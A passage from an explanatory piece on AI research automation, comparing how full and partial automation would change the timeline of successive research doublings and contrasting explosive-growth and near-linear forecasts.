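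The estimates also depend on whether AI automates all of the research. Suppose AI speeds up only half of it in the same example, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. Successive doublings then take 12, 13.5 and 16.9 months, because the half that humans do takes up a growing share of the time.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research automation across a whole economy, where higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the combined feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* instead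 predicts that progress will look closer to linear, because adding agents and computation to a problem also adds waste and repetition.

The results from Kirgis and colleagues suggest that research in mid-2026 was closer to the partly automated case, although that could change quickly. The difference greatly affects any forecast that converts the amount of work into a date. If general AI were ten doublings away in the example above, reaching it would take under four years with full automation, and even infinitely many doublings would take only four. With half the research automated, the ten doublings would take about 59 years.
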